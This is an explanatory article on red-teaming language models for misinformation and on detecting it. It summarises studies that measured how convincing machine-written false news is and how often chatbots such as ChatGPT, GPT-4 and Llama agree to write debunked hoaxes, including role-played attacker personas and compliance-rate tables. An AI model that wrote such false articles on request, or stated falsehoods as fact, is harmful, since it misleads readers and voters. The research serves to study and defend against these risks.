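# Red-teaming language models for plausible misinformation, and the problem of detecting it

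## Misinformation, language models and red teams

Red-teaming a language model for misinformation means trying to make it write or repeat convincing falsehoods, to learn what it will do before someone exploits it. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers, journalists and AI companies have run such tests since 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. Other researchers build tools to detect machine-written text, false claims or deceptive operations already in circulation. Both kinds of work use the same terms, though not everyone means the same thing by them.

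### False claims and false sources

Misinformation is false or misleading claims presented as fact, whether or not the person spreading them means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. The research survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this broad definition of misinformation, "regardless of intent". Official bodies often define it more narrowly. The European Commission limits misinformation to false content shared without harmful intent, so it does not overlap with disinformation. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* does the same, and adds "mal-information" for genuine material shared to cause harm, such as leaked private documents.

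The broad definition has the practical advantage that people can apply it without knowing the writer's intent. *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), from EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, acknowledges that telling deliberate deception from honest error is often difficult or impossible, and that even the boundary with satire is unclear. Language models make this even harder, because the same false paragraph may come from a propagandist who requested it or from a student who asked an innocent question and believed the answer.

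A text can also mislead about its source while its contents are true, or at least arguable. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described accounts run from Russia that were promoting the website of an "International Burke Institute", supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One, a piece on migration governance from a genuine policy institute, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. A fact-checker could check every line of that article and find no errors. Invented reporters serve a similar purpose. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles in real outlets under the names of seven journalists who did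 not exist.

*Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) separates distortion of content (the claims), of actors (who is speaking) and of processes (whether accounts secretly act in concert), and considers whether anyone has disclosed the distortion. A conspiracy theorist who posts under his own name distorts only content. A parody account misrepresents its author but usually admits it. The Burke Institute site hid its operators behind borrowed scholarly articles, which they did not need to falsify.

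### How a language model writes

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step:

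$$p(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th token. Developers obtain these probabilities by pretraining, in which they adjust the model until it fits the patterns of a very large body of text. Nothing in the procedure compares a sentence with the world. The measure of success is resemblance to the training text, and that text contains plenty of errors of its own.

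Cleaning up the training text would not be enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining produces falsehoods even from error-free data. Their argument compares writing a valid statement with an easier task, recognising one. Any language model can do the easier task after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Now test this classifier on a mixture, half of it valid statements and half random errors, and call its rate of mistakes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"). The rate at which the model itself generates errors then satisfies

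$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of plausible-looking statements that are valid and erroneous, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The paper argues that $\delta$ is small after pretraining. For birthdays, the fraction $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is also tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So when the data give no way to tell valid statements from erroneous ones, the model must often produce erroneous ones.

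A language model can write fluently and still get facts wrong. It rarely makes mistakes in spelling and grammar after training on enough text, because these follow patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none, and a wrong date is as grammatical as the right one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a freshly pretrained model to invent at least a fifth of them. They asked one leading model three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known, and got three different wrong dates. They also warn against blaming word-by-word generation, as people who call these systems "autocomplete" tend to do, because the result holds for any model fitted to the distribution of language, however it generates text.

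After pretraining, developers turn the raw model into an assistant in a second stage called post-training. They supply examples of good replies. They also have people or other models compare alternative replies, and they adjust the model to make the preferred kind more probable. Refusals come from the same process. If the examples and ratings consistently favour declining to write a hoax about vaccines, the most likely next tokens after such a request are those that begin a polite refusal. This training teaches the model to refuse a type of request without giving it a way to check facts, and the model may refuse less reliably when a request looks different.

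Post-training also helps with accuracy, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But they argue that most of the tests developers use to compare models work against this, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model that guesses therefore outscores an equally knowledgeable one that admits doubt.

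### Red teams

The "red" in "red team" comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game. The Prussian army took it up in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). American planners kept the colours in their Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators to attack classified computer systems as an intruder would, and commercial computer security later adopted the practice. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed extending it to AI. That report describes a red team as security experts or insiders who plan and carry out attacks on their own organisation, within limits that prevent lasting damage, sometimes against a "blue team" of defenders.

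The meaning of "red-teaming" widened with chatbots. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that the term increasingly covers provoking a model into undesired or simply incorrect responses, without breaking into any system. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, described red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found that wording too vague to regulate with, because it leaves open which flaws count, who should look for them and what happens to the findings. Practice varied too, and only three of the six exercises they examined led to the publication of specific examples of harmful output.

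Majumdar and colleagues instead object that AI red teams mostly probe a finished model, whereas red teams once challenged whole plans, including the assumptions behind them. This is a serious limitation for misinformation, because a false article does little until somebody publishes it and somebody else believes it, and testing the model alone measures neither.

Red teams that work on misinformation take three main forms:

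- **Invited experts.** In October 2023 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence gave 40 postgraduates in health and climate science two hours with Llama 2, a model from Meta. As the Royal Society's *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation* recounts, each student played two of four roles: a well-meaning "Good Samaritan", a profiteer, an attention-seeker or the operator of an influence campaign. They submitted over 260 replies, most of which contained apparent misinformation. That is not a failure rate, since the instructions were to submit a conversation once the model had gone wrong. What specialists add is the ability to notice subtle errors.
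- **Journalists and civil-society auditors.** These teams usually test chatbots from outside, as the public meets them, and start from false claims that are already spreading. The best-known is NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and also sells red-teaming to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Some would call this auditing, and *Organization Matters* (2025) notes that the boundary between the two has blurred.
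- **Automated prompting at scale.** A program sends a model large numbers of requests, often written by a second language model, and software scores the replies. Scoring is the weak point. Feffer and colleagues note that the classifiers used to find offensive replies recognise only the kinds of offence in their training data. Falsehood is probably harder to score, because an insult is visible in the wording while a wrong casualty figure looks like a right one.

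Feffer and colleagues sort teams a little differently, putting crowdworkers and visitors to live events in a separate category. These recruits had little time and tended to keep producing whatever harmful output was easiest, so the harder risks could go untested.

### Falsehoods on request and falsehoods in good faith

A red team may be looking for either of two failures. A model may write false content on request, which is measured by its compliance rate, the share of such requests it fulfils. Or a chatbot may state a known falsehood as true to someone sincerely asking about the news, which is measured by its repetition rate, the share of answers to news questions in which it does so. NewsGuard's testers play both kinds of user. O’Connor (2024), in *How Journalistic Red-Teaming Can Help AI Companies Fix Misinformation Blindspots*, lists an innocent user who asks neutrally, a malign actor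 who wants false content, and between them a user whose question assumes the false story is true.

A model can refuse to write misinformation on request and still give false answers to well-meaning users. In the Royal Society's exercise, Llama 2 generally refused to produce familiar hoaxes about Covid-19. But when a student playing the Good Samaritan asked it about long Covid, it replied that there was no such thing, after the same assurance of being "responsible and ethical" that it gave with a refusal. Training the model to refuse more often would not help that student, who needed a correct answer.

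Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, make a similar division in their taxonomy. They call generation unintentional when an ordinary user receives a hallucination, a plausible falsehood the model has made up. They call it intentional when a user knowingly asks for misinformation. They divide intentional generation further, according to whether the user leaves the substance to the model or supplies a claim or an article for it to expand, reword or distort. When the user supplies the material, the model may contribute only the prose. The taxonomy has no obvious place for a chatbot that passes on a falsehood from a website, because the model did not make it up and the user did not want it.

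The taxonomy also names six types of error. The glosses and examples below are illustrations.

| Type of error | What is wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsubstantiated content | No evidence supports the claim | "Many doctors privately doubt the clinic's figures" |
| Total fabrication | The event or person does not exist | A bridge collapse in a town without a bridge |
| Outdated information | The claim used to be true | A travel ban, reported a year after it ended |
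| Description ambiguity | The wording invites a false reading | "Officials linked to fire", when they put it out |
| Incomplete fact | An omission changes the meaning | A rise in burglaries in March, with no mention of a larger fall in February |
| False context | Genuine material appears in the wrong setting | A real quotation about an old flood, attached to this week's storm |

An article with an incomplete fact or a false context may contain no untrue sentences. Such an article is hard to classify under Chen and Shu's definition of detection, which is labelling a text either "factual" or "nonfactual".

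### Three detection tasks

"Detecting AI misinformation" can mean three things. Authorship detection is deciding whether a machine or a person wrote a text. Falsehood detection is deciding whether its claims are false, whoever wrote it. Campaign detection is finding a deceptive operation from its accounts, websites and behaviour, and it may not involve judging the text. When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said it acted on "their behavior, not the content they posted". In *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, François (2019) quotes that statement and argues that regulators pay too much attention to content, the only part of a campaign that every user can see.

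Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A machine-written weather bulletin can be accurate and innocent, and a worried parent can write a false rumour without help from software or a campaign. The Burke Institute operation was deceptive, but a perfect authorship detector would not have flagged an article it copied from a human scholar, and a perfect falsehood detector might have passed the article too. OpenAI's investigators found the operation through machine-written social media posts that promoted its website. Authorship therefore provided a lead, but it took further work on the website and the accounts to show what the posts were for.

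Judging any detector requires three rates. The true positive rate is the share of the items sought, such as machine-written articles, that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of all other items that it flags. The base rate is the share of all the items examined that are of the kind sought, and it depends on where the detector is used rather than on how good it is. If the base rate is low enough, even a detector with a small false positive rate will flag more items wrongly than correctly.

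## Whether readers find the text plausible

In red-teaming exercises, the team usually judges for itself whether a model's false article is convincing. Staff of the Royal Society and Humane Intelligence graded the students' submissions from their 2023 exercise against a simple rubric. They warned that Llama 2's scholarly tone could hide its mistakes from non-experts, but they did not show any non-experts the replies. To learn whether the public would accept such text, researchers have to show it to people and question them, and the results depend a good deal on the questions.

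### Four measures of plausibility

Researchers have measured at least four things that might count as plausibility. Rated credibility is the score readers give when asked how credible or trustworthy a text is. Failure to tell machine from human text is the share of machine-written items that readers attribute to a person. Belief is the share of readers who accept the claim in the text. Change of opinion is how much reading the text changes their view of a policy, a country or a politician. Belief and change of opinion both need a comparison, either with the same people before reading or with others who read nothing, because some people will already have held the view.

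The same text can do well on one measure of plausibility and badly on another. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) analysed the answers of 697 people who took an online quiz about tweets. For each tweet, respondents judged whether it was true or false, and whether a Twitter user or OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had written it. They recognised GPT-3's false tweets as false 89% of the time, but as machine-written only 40% of the time.

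### GPT-2 and Grover

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019, from a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to one with 1.5 billion. As Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the company wanted time to study the smaller versions before releasing the larger ones. It also gave outside researchers early access. One group looked at whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible, and another at what extremists could do with the model.

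Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers found news stories written by GPT-2 credible. They gave the model the opening of a New York Times article and had it generate the rest. In their first study, they generated 20 continuations with each of three model sizes and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. They found those from the two larger versions credible around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for real Times articles.

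A follow-up used stories that were not hand-picked. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each size of the model, all from the first sentence of a report on the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each size, 200 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, each read one story. They rated its believability, accuracy and clarity, which Kreps and McCain combined into an index from 1 to 10. The means were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from the smallest model to the largest, and the difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant.

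The readers' comments are more informative than the averages. One person noticed that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. But many others who spotted inaccuracies or missing sources explained them away and said they based their score on the story's general plausibility. Some readers suspected "fake news", but none said they thought the story lacked a human author. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because readers were asked what they had in mind when they judged the story's credibility, and in 2019 very few people would probably have thought of a machine author unprompted.

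The extremism study, by a research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, did not measure readers' reactions. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, meaning that they trained it further, on four collections of extremist writing: anarchist, Marxist-Leninist, Islamist and far-right. They then counted distinctive words, had software sort the output by topic, and found that each model mostly kept to its ideology. One exception was the far-right model, which once produced several lines calling for the destruction of Christian power before it returned to attacking Islam. Solaiman and colleagues write that the centre confirmed that fine-tuning makes the text seem more human, but in its own account, in an appendix, the centre lists a survey of readers as future work.

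Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes complete news articles, including the headline and byline. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), they wanted to study such a generator before propagandists had one. They compared reputable news and human-written propaganda with articles that Grover wrote from the headlines and publication details of each. Three paid raters scored every article, with 100 articles in each of the four groups. Grover's imitations of reputable news scored below the originals, but its versions of the propaganda were rated more trustworthy than the originals, averaging 2.42 out of 3 compared with 2.19.

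The paper's statement that humans find Grover's disinformation more trustworthy goes further than this result supports. The raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, and Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that this question emphasises style. Grover had learned to write from news sites, and sounding like a newspaper may be enough to score higher than a crude propaganda site on that question. Grover also "rewrote" the propaganda without seeing the original articles. It used only the headline and details such as the website and date to write a new text and then a new headline. The new articles fitted their headlines somewhat less well than the human ones did (2.64 against 2.85 out of 3), so Grover would have improved a propagandist's style but given them somewhat less control of the message.

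### Credible stories that changed few minds

Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, brought together the Cornell work and added a test of partisanship. In that test, 1,506 participants each read a story about a caravan of Central American migrants heading to the US border. Some read an original from the left-leaning Huffington Post, the Associated Press or the right-leaning Fox News. Others read a GPT-2 version with one of the same three slants, with or without a disclaimer. Partisanship affected how credible people found a story, but across the experiments, reading the machine-written text did little to change people's views on policy.

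So text that readers found credible did little to change their opinions. This is not very surprising, because GPT-2 was continuing news reports, and a report on a seized ship contains no particular argument. The result does not show that machine-written text cannot persuade.

Kreps and colleagues also conclude that people are largely incapable of telling machine-written from human-written text. The questionnaires for their first two experiments, printed in the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, include questions about credibility, willingness to share the story and political opinions, but none about who or what wrote it. For those experiments, at least, they infer the conclusion from similar credibility ratings. But readers can give two texts the same rating even when they know which one a machine wrote.

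### Persuasion and belief with GPT-3

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) obtained access to GPT-3 before its general release. Their report, *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), divides the writing in a disinformation campaign into six tasks and assesses the model on each.

| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | CSET's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative reiteration | Many short messages on one theme | Excellent with little human involvement |
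| Narrative elaboration | A medium-length story from a short cue such as a headline | Good, and more consistent after fine-tuning |
| Narrative manipulation | A news article rewritten to fit another worldview | Reasonably good, in a small test |
| Narrative seeding | New material for a conspiracy theory | Easy imitation of the style; effect on followers unclear |
| Narrative wedging | Messages aimed at members of a particular group | Credible within minutes with a human operator; prone to stereotypes and racist language |
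| Narrative persuasion | Messages meant to change a political view | Able to shift survey answers when people select the messages |

CSET reports a change in readers' opinions only for narrative persuasion. The survey covered two issues, the withdrawal of troops from Afghanistan and sanctions on China, and had a sample of 1,171 Americans, according to IFLScience's *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*. After people read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by humans, the proportion opposed to the sanctions doubled. This is hard to interpret without the starting point, since it could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. Still, it contrasts sharply with what Kreps and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that CSET's messages argued for a position. Many people may also lack firm views on sanctions against China.

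However, an honest person can also argue against sanctions, so a survey of this kind cannot show whether good arguments or false claims persuaded readers. To find out, researchers need to ask readers about the claims themselves.

Spitale and colleagues asked people to judge whether tweets were accurate. Their quiz drew on 220 tweets, half from Twitter users and half from GPT-3, about eleven subjects such as vaccine safety, climate change and the flat Earth. Half of each group were accurate. Respondents believed 11% of GPT-3's false tweets and 8% of the human ones, and the "disinforms better" in the paper's title rests on this gap of three percentage points. The gap was much larger for accurate tweets. Respondents believed 84% of GPT-3's but only 72% of those written by people, perhaps because GPT-3's were easier to read.

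The material and the setting also partly explain the low rate of belief. Most adults have already made up their minds about the flat Earth, and people taking a quiz about disinformation are looking for it. More than 11% of readers would probably believe an unfamiliar falsehood in an ordinary news feed.

The respondents could not tell human tweets from machine-written ones. They attributed 63% of each kind to a human, because they preferred that answer. If the quiz had contained only GPT-3's tweets, the model would have seemed to fool readers most of the time, and nobody would have known that readers judged human tweets the same way. The respondents seem to have sensed the difficulty. By the end, before they saw their results, their average confidence in spotting machine-written text had fallen from about 2.7 to 1.7 on a five-point scale, although their confidence in spotting disinformation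 had risen.

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) measured belief against a more realistic benchmark, real propaganda. They took six short articles that journalists and researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three articles on the subject of each. They also summarized the main point of each original in one sentence, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US-Mexico border wall. Several of these sentences were false, and others were debatable.

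In December 2021, 8,221 American adults first said whether they agreed with four of the six sentences without reading anything about them, and these answers served as the control. They then read articles on the other two subjects, some original and some by GPT-3, and said whether they agreed with those sentences. Agreement was 24.4% without reading an article, 43.5% after reading one by GPT-3 and 47.4% after reading an original. GPT-3's articles raised agreement by about five-sixths as much as the real propaganda did. The effects were similar across political leanings, news habits and the other characteristics that the researchers examined.

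The experiments set very different tasks, which may explain how one article produced a gain as large as 19 percentage points when only 11% of people believed GPT-3's false tweets. Spitale and colleagues asked people to spot falsehoods on famous controversies. Goldstein and colleagues gave people an article on a subact most probably knew little about and asked for their opinion straight afterwards, when the article may have been the only information they had.

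The propaganda experiment also shows that a text can change readers' beliefs even when most of them don't consider it trustworthy. Only 38.7% of respondents considered the original articles trustworthy, and barely half thought them well written, yet the articles nearly doubled agreement with their claims. GPT-3's articles scored as high as the originals or higher on both ratings.

### Machine text against a human baseline

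*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025), from the Alan Turing Institute in London, is the most extensive test of whether machine-written disinformation passes as human. It compared 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024, with 2,340 participants living in the UK who took part between March and June 2024. The material covered four stages of an imagined operation: the opening of a news article, a social media profile, a post about the news and a reply to the post. Two of the three experiments concerned a fictitious accusation that a member of Parliament had misused campaign funds, one in a left-wing voice and the other in a right-wing voice. The third concerned a false claim that the date of local elections had changed, and all its participants lived in London.

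Each participant saw texts from only one model, mixed with an equal number that another group of researchers had written to the same instructions, and labelled each text as human or machine. Williams and colleagues call the share of a model's texts that people labelled human its "humanness". Nine of the 13 models averaged above 50%. Meta's Llama 3 scored 62% and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro 59%, both higher than the human-written texts shown with them. Age, sex, education and politics made little difference to how often people were wrong.

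The study's design may partly explain why participants judged these two models' texts to be human more often than the texts people wrote. Participants probably expected about half the texts to be machine-written, so anyone who labelled more of the machine's texts human had fewer "human" labels left for the real ones. Consistent with this, the humanness of the models had a correlation of −0.92 with that of the human texts beside them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but they also see the result as a possible warning that good imitations will make people doubt genuine writing. The human texts were also a modest benchmark, because they were written by knowledgeable researchers rather than professional propagandists or angry constituents.

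The models were still weak on local detail. Average humanness was 53% for the left-wing accusation, 48% for the right-wing one and 44% for the false election date. Ten of the 13 models had their worst result on the election date, and neither Llama 3 nor Gemini beat the human writers on it.

Newer models generally did better, and the two oldest, GPT-2 and Google's T5, did worst. There is weaker evidence that larger versions of the same model are more convincing. In Kreps and McCain's follow-up, the smallest version of GPT-2 had a mean credibility of 6.07 according to OpenAI's report on the model, but 6.65 according to Williams and colleagues, who cite the later journal article. The largest version's lead over the smallest is 0.84 points with the earlier figures and 0.28 with the later ones.

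Some results are less favourable to language models. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Bashardoust and colleagues in which readers rated machine-written fake news as less accurate than human-written fake news. They also cite two earlier studies by Kobi Hackenburg and co-authors. One, on 24 models, found that larger models wrote only marginally more persuasive messages, mainly because they were better at staying coherent and on topic. In the other, messages that GPT-4 had tailored to a reader's personal data were not significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

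### From single messages to conversations

The models in all these experiments are now several generations old. The results show what GPT-2, GPT-3 and the models of early 2024 could do, but they are not an upper limit on what the systems of 2026 can do. The experiments also used static articles, while people now mostly encounter language models in conversation, where the model can answer objections.

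*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, December 2025) describes three experiments with almost 77,000 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27%. Model size and personalisation mattered less. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

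This finding is uncomfortable for misinformation because a campaigner could ask only for persuasion and get falsehoods along with it. But the falsehoods may not be what persuaded people. The researchers attribute much of the effect to the models' ability to supply large amounts of relevant information in a conversation. A model pushed to produce more facts may run out of accurate ones, which would make the errors a by-product.

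### Who picks the text

In these experiments, people often filtered the model's output before readers saw it. For their first experiment, Kreps and colleagues discarded stories that had bad grammar, contained factual mistakes or wandered off the subject. One rejected story about North Korean affairs digressed into a long passage about an Easter cake. For the partisanship experiment, two people ranked 20 outputs for quality and the researchers used the best. CSET also had people select the messages for its persuasion survey.

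Selecting outputs this way removes the mistakes that might have made readers suspicious. That suits the question Kreps and colleagues asked, which was what a malicious person with decent English and some spare time could achieve, because such a person would also discard text with obvious mistakes. But the result reflects the work of a model and a human editor together, so it overstates what the model could do alone.

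Goldstein and colleagues measured how much human involvement adds to GPT-3's persuasiveness. Agreement was 43.5% among readers of unselected GPT-3 articles. After a person removed the two of the 18 articles that failed to make the intended point, agreement was 45.6%, no longer significantly below the 47.4% for real propaganda. For a separate set of articles, the researchers improved the English of the material they gave GPT-3, and agreement was 46.4% without any selection. Choosing the best of three articles on each subject from this set raised agreement to 52.7%, above the figure for real propaganda.

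The figure of 52.7% is probably too high, because the "best" article on each subject was the one that won the most agreement in the survey itself. Even if three articles are equally persuasive, chance will put one of them ahead, and an average over six such winners will be inflated. The original propaganda had only one article per subject, so its average was not raised in this way. A propagandist would have to choose without seeing the answers, or pay for a survey first. The smaller gain from removing the two articles that missed the point does not have this problem, because they could be identified just by reading them.

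Human selection also adds to the cost of generated text. Williams and colleagues estimate that ten articles a day would cost about $4,500 a month from a commercial content service in China and 30 cents from Gemini, but their estimate leaves out the wages of anyone who reads and sorts the output. The need for sorting seems to have declined since GPT-2, however. Williams and colleagues did not remove refusals from the texts they showed participants, which lowered the scores of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, and texts from most of the models still passed as human more often than not.

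### From "could not tell" to "were deceived"

A reader who mistakes machine-written text for a person's may still not believe what it says. Williams and colleagues also told their participants in advance that the content was fictional. We therefore can't infer from Llama 3's score of 62% how many Londoners would have gone to vote on the wrong day. Estimating that would require measuring belief and then behaviour, and the experiment was not designed to measure either.

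The participants also read differently from ordinary readers. Goldstein and colleagues turned away people who failed attention checks and dropped anyone who finished the survey in under three minutes. Spitale and colleagues removed the fastest respondents, and those who remained spent 20 to 29 seconds on an average tweet, far longer than most people spend on one in a feed. Careful reading could make falsehoods easier to catch, but it could equally give an article more influence than it would have on someone who saw only the headline. Paid raters can also read too hastily. Solaiman and colleagues cite work by Ippolito and colleagues in which Mechanical Turk workers did no better than chance at recognising machine-written passages, while university students who had first gone through examples together did much better. A finding that people cannot recognise machine-written text may therefore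 apply mainly to people without practice or much reason to try.

Most of these studies also tested a single exposure, with questions immediately afterwards. Goldstein and colleagues think their estimate is therefore too low, because a real campaign can show the same person many differently worded articles with the same message. That is reasonable, but asking the questions immediately probably raised the estimate. People who agree with a sentence a minute after reading an article in its favour may have forgotten both within a week, and the experiment did not follow them up.

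The experiments also usually showed people the text without a recognisable publisher or rival accounts. Outside a survey, a reader who comes across a false election date can check the council's website, see a neighbour's correction or notice that no newspaper has the story. The experiments left out such warnings, but also the fake endorsements that a campaign would try to supply. *Generative propaganda*, a study of the state-backed site DCWeekly, gets a little closer to real conditions by surveying people about articles the site published before and after it adopted AI.

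A campaign may not need to change anyone's mind. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times*, which presents Kreps and McCain's research, describes the Russian operation around the 2016 US election as an attempt to entrench existing attitudes rather than alter them. It also mentions the tactic of producing so much noise that citizens stop listening. People who already agree with a false story, or who give up on the news, would show little or no change of opinion in a survey about policy.

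## How often models agree to write false news

The readers in these experiments saw text that a model had agreed to write. Chatbots decline some requests for false content, so red teams report a compliance rate, the share of these requests that a model fulfils. Many papers call it the "attack success rate" or the "misinformation generation rate". Published figures range from under 10% to 100%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from how researchers choose the requests and mark the answers.

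A typical test starts from claims that fact-checkers have already debunked, so the researchers don't have to check them again. They turn each claim into a request, usually for a news article or a social media post, and send the requests to one or more models. People then read the outputs and decide which ones fulfilled the request. If there are too many to read, another language model, called the judge, does this instead.

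### The tests of 2023

NewsGuard ran the best-known early test. Its analysts asked ChatGPT for articles, essays and television scripts based on 100 false narratives from the company's database of 1,131. ChatGPT complied for 80 of them, though some took as many as five tries (Brewster, Arvanitis and Sadeghi, 2023, *The Next Great Misinformation Superspreader*). Two months later, the analysts sent the same requests to GPT-4, which OpenAI had introduced as 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content. GPT-4 complied for all 100 (Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster, 2023, *Despite OpenAI's Promises, the Company's New AI Tool Produces Misinformation More Frequently*).

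These findings do not necessarily conflict. OpenAI's figure came from its own evaluations of disallowed content in general. A model could get better at refusing most disallowed content but worse at refusing hoaxes because it follows instructions better.

NewsGuard counted a reply as misinformation if it contained false claims, even if the chatbot went on to debunk them. Brewster and colleagues point out that the disclaimers usually came after several paragraphs of falsehoods, so a propagandist could delete them. The rule makes sense for measuring malicious use, but it hides a difference between the models. GPT-4 attached disclaimers to 23 of its 100 replies, which leaves 77 without. The older model included them in 51 replies. It produced between 29 and 49 false replies with no disclaimer, depending on whether those 51 include its 20 refusals. Counting only false replies without disclaimers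 would therefore have widened the gap between the two models from 20 points to at least 28.

In February, NewsGuard cited the January result when it launched a service that sells AI developers data on the reliability of news sources.

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues ran a more systematic test later in 2023 for *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They chose 20 narratives, four each on Covid-19, the war in Ukraine, other health topics, American elections and regional news. Ten models each wrote six articles per narrative, three from a title alone and three from a title and a short summary, making 1,200 in all. Team members rated the 840 articles from seven of the models, and GPT-4 rated the rest.

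Only two of those seven models objected. Falcon, an open-weight model, refused 35 of its 120 requests and added a disclaimer to 11 more articles. ChatGPT refused three and added 12 disclaimers. In a preliminary version of the experiment a few months earlier, ChatGPT had objected 25 times rather than 15, so the rate can change over time under the same product name.

The models were more likely to dispute famous hoaxes, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, than regional ones, such as a false story about voting cards in Nigeria's 2023 election. Vykopal and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too little about the regional stories for the models to refute them. If that is right, tests based on famous American hoaxes will overstate how cautious models are in most of the world.

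### Other languages and countries

In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) based their requests on 9,815 fact-checks published in India and the United States between 2022 and 2024, in English, Spanish and Hindi. Translating American hoaxes into Hindi would not have been a proper test, because few propagandists in India would use them. Software grouped related claims into 501 narratives, one of which combined 20 claims linking celebrity deaths to Covid-19 vaccines. For each narrative, a language model drew up a "knowledge graph", a map of the people, places and things involved and the connections between them. GPT-4o used the map to write a request for a tweet, and the researchers sent the requests to four models.

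A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5, and scores of 4 or 5 counted as compliance. The rates were as follows.

| Model | English, US | Spanish, US | English, India | Hindi, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.4% | 97.3% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 82.6% | 55.4% | 85.5% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 29.4% | 17.6% | 36.1% | 39.3% |

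Cuevas and colleagues report rates above 80% in every language and place for "several models", but in these results only the two OpenAI models reach that level throughout. The Llama models did not show the expected weakness outside English either, at least in Spanish, where they complied least. But the smaller Llama model was less consistent than it looks, because its rate in Hindi rose above 70% when the test asked for news headlines instead of tweets.

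How the team built the requests mattered about as much as the language. GPT-4o mini agreed to an average of 97% of requests based on a whole narrative, but 73% of those based on a single claim. For GPT-4o, the averages were 90% and 69%.

In this experiment, GPT-4o wrote the requests, answered them and judged the answers. Cuevas and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate its score, because any request it wrote had already passed its own safeguards once. The rates stayed fairly stable when a Llama model wrote the requests. Two human coders also checked 200 of the outputs, and agreed with the judge almost perfectly on the American ones but only moderately on the Indian ones, where one coder was much less likely to call a text a violation.

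*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) covered far more of the world with a dataset called GlobalLies. Native speakers collected 50 to 60 false claims that circulated in 2025 in each of eight regions: the United States, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon and the Arab countries. They turned these into 440 requests for articles and translated each request into all eight regions' languages. Native speakers also marked each model's replies, and in a trial of 100 replies they agreed 97% of the time.

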